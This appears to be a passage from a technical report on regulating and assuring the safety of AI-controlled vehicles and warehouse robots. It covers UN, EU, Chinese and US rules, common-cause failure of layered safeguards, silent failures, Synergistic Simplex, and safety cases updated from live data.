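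Under the January draft, makers must report "critical and significant occurrences" once the vehicles are on the road, and the vehicles must record safety-relevant data, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This reporting duty could be much wider than the American one and might cover a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything. The authority that approved a vehicle type can withdraw its approval if the vehicles no longer conform.

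Bennett Jones also reports that an automated driving system cannot rely on self-modifying, real-time learning. Such a ban would prevent a car from changing its own controller while driving, but companies could still train new versions centrally. Europe's machinery law, by contrast, allows machines to do some learning while they operate.

CLEPA, the association of European car suppliers, expects Regulation No. 185 to take effect in late 2026 or early 2027 (*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework*, 2026), but the law firm Shoosmiths notes in *UN automated driving regulation* that the date is unconfirmed. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the UN notifies participating countries of a new regulation, which then stands unless more than a fifth of them object. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026) gives 20 October 2026 as the expected date for new regulations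 adopted in March to take effect, about seven months after the vote. The same interval would bring Regulation No. 185 into effect in late January 2027.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set up an EU procedure for approving driverless vehicles, so the EU does not have to wait for the UN rules. Under this procedure, an approval authority or its technical service assesses the automated driving system before sale.

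Important details of the UN rules are still open. The agenda for a December 2026 meeting, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes safety performance indicators and "end-to-end" systems, in which one network turns camera images into steering commands, much as a VLA does. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation (FIA) calls the rules a beginning, not the "definitive validation" of the technology.

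### China

China has its own compulsory standard, GB 44721:2026, for vehicles that drive themselves in some conditions, with or without a person ready to take over. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard was published on 30 July 2026 and applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative told the UN working party in January that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions.

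The standard also regulates the fallback. If the person does not take over when prompted, the car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition and be able to change lanes to do so. Changing lanes keeps many cars from stopping in fast traffic. But the Cruise crash showed that a car that can move to a better place also needs a reliable way to decide when to stay where it is.

In 2026, China presented a standards system for humanoid robots, which is a plan for the standards the industry needs, and in August it presented a draft guideline, which is not binding. Neither document requires makers to prove anything before they sell a humanoid.

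### The United States

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves a car before sale. The standards cover features including brakes, lights and crash protection, but not how well an automated system drives. A company can therefore certify a driverless car with conventional controls without showing the government any evidence about how the car drives.

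Federal control comes afterwards. A maker that finds a safety defect has five working days to notify NHTSA and must repair the vehicles free of charge. If the maker disagrees that there is a defect, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall. A new design therefore does not have to wait for officials who may lack the expertise to judge it, but the agency may learn of a fault only after the public has encountered it, as it did with the school buses.

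A recall also does not necessarily take cars off the road while the maker works on the repair. Some states can do so by suspending permits. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, three weeks after the dragging, and the company had to stop driverless operation there immediately. Other states' power to stop a fleet depends on their own laws.

Federal rules may change. At the UN meeting in January, the American representative said her government would publish the draft global regulation for public comment (GlobalAutoRegs). In a paper for an October meeting, NHTSA listed "potential chapters" on safety cases, verification and continuous safety monitoring, among other subjects (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)), but the list places no duty on manufacturers.

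The warehouse robot faces even fewer federal requirements. The workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no standard specifically for robots. It applies general rules on guarding machines and on cutting their power during maintenance, and employers must protect workers from recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure them. The warehouse must meet these duties, and it usually knows less about the VLA than the VLA's maker does. OSHA can inspect the warehouse and fine it, but if the employer refuses to stop a machine that poses an imminent danger, OSHA has to ask a federal court for an order.

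### ISO 10218

Industry standards fill part of this gap. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, came out in a new edition in 2025. Part 1 applies to robot makers and Part 2 to integrators. The standard is voluntary, but buyers can require it in contracts, and OSHA can use industry standards as evidence that a hazard is recognised. The United States has adopted ISO 10218 as a national standard, R15.06.

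The robot's maker has to provide safety functions such as an emergency stop and show that each is reliable enough. The integrator then assesses the complete application, because an arm that is harmless with a soft gripper may be dangerous with a knife. Before handing over the installation, the integrator has to verify and validate the protective measures. Where the robot may touch people, this includes checking the force and pressure of contact against limits for different parts of the body. The user receives instructions for maintenance and inspection.

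This works for the warehouse robot's arm and for any safeguard that an engineer can name and test separately. The robot's base needs another standard for the risks of driving around. ISO 10218 does not specify how many correct placements would make a VLA acceptable, or how to renew that evidence after an update.

### Does any regime accept monitoring in place of evidence?

| Regime | Before use | Afterwards | Who can stop the machine |
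|---|---|---|---|
| EU machinery law | Risk and conformity assessment, with a notified body for self-evolving safety systems | Logs, correction and recall; monitoring of high-risk AI due by August 2028 | National authorities |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Audited safety management, safety case, simulation, track and road tests | Monitoring, reports of occurrences, data recording | The approval authority |
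| China, automated cars | Compliance with GB 44721, from July 2027 for new types | Recall of defective cars | The national market regulator |
| US, cars | The maker's own certification, which does not cover automated driving | Crash reports, defect notices and recall | NHTSA through recalls, some states through permits |
| US, robots at work | No approval; the employer must control recognised hazards | Reports of serious injuries | A federal court at OSHA's request |
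| ISO 10218 | Verified safety functions and a validated installation | Maintenance and inspection by the user | Nobody, since it is voluntary |

None of these regimes lets a maker substitute monitoring for the evidence otherwise required. The European Union similarly requires emergency stops to be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them".

In practice, American rules for driverless cars come closest to accepting monitoring in place of verification before deployment, because the federal government regulates how these cars drive almost entirely through reports and recalls. But a company can put its cars on the road under the same federal rules whether it studies every near miss or files only the compulsory crash reports. For warehouse robots, federal law requires neither prior approval nor monitoring of the controller.

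Under the UN rules, the authority accepts a reasoned safety argument instead of requiring fixed pass marks, partly because data from the road can later contradict that argument. A maker that promises good monitoring but has no safety case still gets no approval. The arrangement works only if authorities are willing to withdraw an approval when the data contradict the argument. The rules were adopted in June 2026, and no authority has yet had to withdraw an approval under them.

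## Do the safeguards fail together?

A safety case for the warehouse robot would probably rely on several imperfect safeguards, on the assumption that one catches what another misses. Multiplying their miss rates gives a very low combined rate, but that figure is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. In practice they often share sensors, training data, software or a network, so one event can defeat several at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Using different sensors and methods, and adding physical limits, makes such failures less likely or less harmful, but usually slows the work or causes more false stops.

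### Three layers that each miss 10%

Suppose that three layers protect people from the robot and that each misses 10% of hazards. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same hazard in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of cases. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses have a cause that affects all three. Engineers call this share β, the beta factor. With $n$ layers that each miss a share $p$ of hazards, the share that gets past all of them is about

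$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^n = 0.01 + 0.09^3 \approx 1.07\%,$$

nearly eleven times as much as with independent layers.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.08% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1.81% | 1.07% | 1.01% |

When β is 10%, adding a fourth layer barely reduces the number of hazards that get through, whereas lowering β to 1% would cut that number by more than 80%.

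According to exida's *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 gives a β of 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment. These ranges are for conventional equipment and are a poor guide to how often a VLA and a monitor trained on the same images fail together.

PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, states the formula's main assumption, that the common cause disables every component in the group. That is too pessimistic for a pallet that blocks two sensors out of three. The formula can also be too optimistic, because it treats all other misses as independent. Suppose that each layer misses 5% of people in good light and 55% in dim light, and that a tenth of encounters happen in dim light. Each layer then misses 10% on average. Even if the layers fail independently in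 each kind of light, all three miss the same person in 1.7% of encounters, almost always in dim light.

The maker can estimate β by testing all three layers on the same staged hazards. Out of 1,000 hazards, about one should get past every layer if the layers are independent, and about 11 if β is 10%. The tests have to include dim light and blocked views, or the layers will look more independent than they are.

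### What the warehouse robot's safeguards share

To find components that might fail together, the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, groups those that are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A similar search on the warehouse robot finds at least five shared causes:

| Shared cause | Safeguards it can defeat | Protection that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A pallet blocks the camera | The VLA's own avoidance and any monitor that uses the same camera | A lidar mounted elsewhere |
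| The training images contain hardly any crouching people | The VLA and a person detector trained on the same images | The lidar rule |
| The assumed friction of the floor is wrong | The digital twin's tests and the monitor's braking model | Measured stopping distances |
| The network fails | Remote operators, fleet monitoring and a VLA that runs in the cloud | Brakes and a monitor on the robot |
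| An update contains an error | Every safeguard changed in the same release | Safeguards in separate hardware |

In Stanford Law School's example, a pallet blocks the view of an aisle. If the vision-language-action (VLA) model and the safety layer both depend on that view, the safety layer may confirm the VLA's mistake. If both then classify the aisle as empty, their matching results are hardly better evidence than one result alone.

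If the digital twin and the monitor use the same wrong friction value, tests on the twin can miss a fault in the monitor. Suppose the robots move to a warehouse where the polished floor allows a deceleration of only 1.2 metres per second squared, while the twin and the monitor both assume 2. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a margin of 20 centimetres, the monitor permits full speed until an obstacle is 1.21 metres away. The base needs 1.39 metres to stop, so it hits a stationary obstacle at about 0.65 metres per second. Ten thousand tasks on the twin would not reveal this, because the twin assumes the same deceleration as the monitor. If the twin corrects its estimate after each real stop, as described earlier, it needs about ten stops to come within 0.1 metres per second squared of the true value. A brake test on the new floor before the first shift would reveal the error immediately.

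A network outage cuts off remote help just when many robots may need it. Similarly, the San Francisco power cut knocked out traffic lights and overloaded Waymo's remote staff. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing such robots, therefore requires onboard safety-critical protection to keep working when central monitoring or remote services fail. The maker can also release updates to the VLA and its monitor separately, so that one faulty release doesn't change both. It then has to test the new VLA with both the old and new monitors.

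Commercial pressure can also weaken several layers at once. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax safeguards to improve performance and take the absence of accidents as proof that nothing has changed. If the warehouse complains about false stops and the maker makes all three layers less sensitive, each might miss 20% of hazards instead of 10%. Even if the layers still fail independently, the share of hazards that gets past all three rises from 0.1% to 0.8%, and months may pass before anyone is hurt.

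### Silent failures

A shared cause is especially dangerous when it sets off no alarm. In a silent failure, a robot acts confidently on a false or incomplete picture of the world. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by the head of the company STATE16, defines it more exactly as authorising an action that is unsafe in the true state of the world, or that the available evidence is too weak to justify. By this definition, driving at full speed past a blocked view is a silent failure even if nobody is there.

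Or works through the case of a warehouse robot on its way to a pallet at 1.2 metres per second. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, it needs

$$1.2 \times 0.25 + \frac{1.2^2}{2 \times 1.6} + 0.2 = 0.95 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. Something blocks part of the view, so the sensors can vouch for only 0.8 metres of free space, but an out-of-date map shows the whole aisle as clear. The VLA proposes a shortcut through it. A filter for harmful instructions finds nothing wrong with "move to the target pallet", and the motor controller accepts the speed because it uses the same map. No component crashes or reports an error, and the VLA's confidence in its plan is no help because the plan fits the false map.

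A monitor can prevent this by checking whether the data justify the action, assuming the worst case consistent with those data. If people walk at up to 1.6 metres per second, for example, a map that is one second old may overstate the distance to the nearest person by up to 1.6 metres. A monitor that subtracts this possible error slows the robot as its data get older. The method fails if the monitor has no sign that the data are bad. A lidar knocked slightly upwards in its mount still provides fresh, precise distances but misses anyone crouching, and only information from another source can expose that error.

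### What independence costs

A camera and a lidar fail for partly different reasons. Dim light affects a camera much more than a lidar, which supplies its own light, while glass and shiny film can cause false lidar readings. But if both sensors sit on the same mast, one pallet can block both, so the maker has to mount them apart or add cameras to the warehouse.

A robot with two sensors also needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose each sensor misses 10% of people and causes a false stop in 5% of harmless encounters, and that these errors are independent. If either sensor can stop the robot, the pair misses 1% of people but causes false stops in almost 10% of harmless encounters. If both have to agree, false stops fall to 0.25%, but the pair misses 19% of people, nearly twice as many as one sensor alone. A second sensor therefore improves safety only if either sensor can stop the robot,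 and that rule interrupts the warehouse's work more often.

Using different methods can make safeguards less likely to fail together, even if they share a sensor. A neural network may miss a person in an unusual posture because of bias in its training data. A program that only checks the lidar's points for solid objects has no training data and so avoids that bias, but it can't distinguish a picker from a stack of boxes and may stop for both.

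Physical limits reduce harm even when every detector fails. Cutting the base's speed from 1.5 to 0.3 metres per second reduces the energy of a collision by a factor of 25, but the robot then takes 100 seconds instead of 20 to travel a 30-metre aisle. A gripper that can press with only 50 newtons per finger is less likely to injure a hand, but at a friction coefficient of 0.5 it can hold a crate of only about 5 kilograms. These limits belong in the motor electronics or the mechanics, because a faulty update could remove a limit that exists only in the robot's main software.

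### A tested compromise: Synergistic Simplex

A separate, simple detector can make a self-driving car stop unnecessarily. In an earlier design called Perception Simplex, a verified lidar program looks for obstacles the learned system has missed and stops the car if it finds one. Engineers can prove that the program detects any obstacle tall enough for its distance. But it has no information about lanes, so it may stop the car for an obstacle in the next lane.

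In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) let the verified program use the learned system's lane detection, so that it still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane but only releases the throttle for one in the next lane. Designers normally forbid such a link because errors in the learned system could then affect the safeguard. Bansal and colleagues prove that the protection against missed obstacles survives if lane detection neither feeds into obstacle detection nor depends on it. They don't let the verified program use information from earlier processing steps that obstacle detection relies on, because one fault there could mislead both the learned detector and its safeguard.

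They tested the design in a driving simulator, running each combination of design and obstacle position ten times. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed the commands the learned system had given on an empty road.

| Design | Runs with a collision, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time of completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
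| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

A difference as large as that between one and seven completed routes would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Both safeguards stopped the car for obstacles in its own lane, which ended the run. A second link is meant to avoid such stops by giving the learned system the obstacle's location so it can plan a way around it. In a separate simulator, cars with this link completed 29 of 39 routes. Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested both links in one system.

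The experiments assume working sensors, stationary obstacles and correct lane detection, so they leave out the most worrying common causes. The definition of independence is also narrow. It lets lane and obstacle detection share sensor data, so a dirty lens could spoil both. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that neither safeguard guarantees safety in that case, and their formulas show how much the new link between lane detection and the safeguard raises the risk of an accident. Suppose a lane error causes an accident by itself 10% of the time, a missed obstacle does so 50% of the time without a safeguard, and a lane error misleads the safeguard 50% of the time. If both detectors fail, the probability of an accident is 10% with Perception Simplex, 33% with Synergistic Simplex and 55% with no safeguard. Synergistic Simplex gives up some protection against joint failures to avoid needless stops.

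The same approach could keep the warehouse robot from stopping for racks and parked pallets beside its path. The proof does not cover pickers who walk into that path.

### Safety cases tied to live data

Safeguards that are independent at approval may not stay independent. Somebody may move a camera, or a supplier may retrain the detector on the VLA's images. People have to reassess and update an ordinary safety case by hand, as *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) points out, so it can become wrong without anyone noticing. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) uses an example from aviation to propose a safety case that changes with the system. In a dynamic safety case, live data test the assumptions behind the claims, and a failed assumption triggers a response the maker specified in advance.

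According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, each monitored assumption needs a signal with an update rate, a threshold, a response with a deadline, and somebody with the authority to resolve the problem. For the friction value, the signal could be the length of every stop from full speed, measured by lidar because wheels can slip. If any stop exceeds 0.6 metres, the robot limits itself to 1 metre per second before its next task, and the site's safety engineer decides when to lift the limit. Even on the polished floor, the base can brake from that speed within 0.42 metres. The maker can monitor independence the same way, with a safety performance indicator that counts people recorded by the warehouse's own cameras but missed by both the robot's camera and its lidar.

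A dynamic safety case can also recalculate how much confidence a claim deserves. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, start from $r$ observations that support a claim and $s$ that contradict it:

$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{disbelief} = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

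Herd and colleagues give the example of a traffic-cone detector that found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106, which gives a belief of 95.6%. If it then missed ten in a row on the road, adding them to the count would lower the belief only to 95.2%, because the earlier successes far outnumber them. They therefore use a rule that cuts belief immediately after a violation and rebuilds it gradually. The resulting figure responds faster but is no longer an ordinary estimate of probability, so a maker shouldn't read it as a failure rate.

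The live data can fail too. If the network goes down, the software receives no reports of violated assumptions, and confidence in the assurance case could stay high for that reason alone. The software should therefore treat missing data as a failed assumption after a set time. *ACCESS* (2024), a method for building safety-critical systems around assurance cases, requires the software evaluating the case to report only whether it is still valid and never to control the machine. This prevents a fault in the evaluation from moving the robot directly, but another component then has to respond when the case is no longer valid.

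Much of this is still a proposal. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) describe a scheme for a robot that inspects nuclear stores. A violated assumption would reopen the claim that depends on it, and after a change, engineers would renew evidence according to its cost and importance for safety. They have built only the pre-deployment part, which rewrites sections of the argument when results from one of their two verification tools change. The parts for operation and later changes are still designs. Denney and Pai want to use measurements to show how much a weakened safeguard raises the overall risk, and have a preliminary version in software. Herd and colleagues have demonstrated their rule only in simulation.

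Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* that practical applications "remain scarce" for robots that work beside people. They propose templates for such robots and a digital twin to reduce uncertainty while the robot works. But if the same twin supplied the original evidence, it could repeat its own error, such as the wrong friction value. At least some of the live data therefore have to come from measurements that don't depend on the twin.
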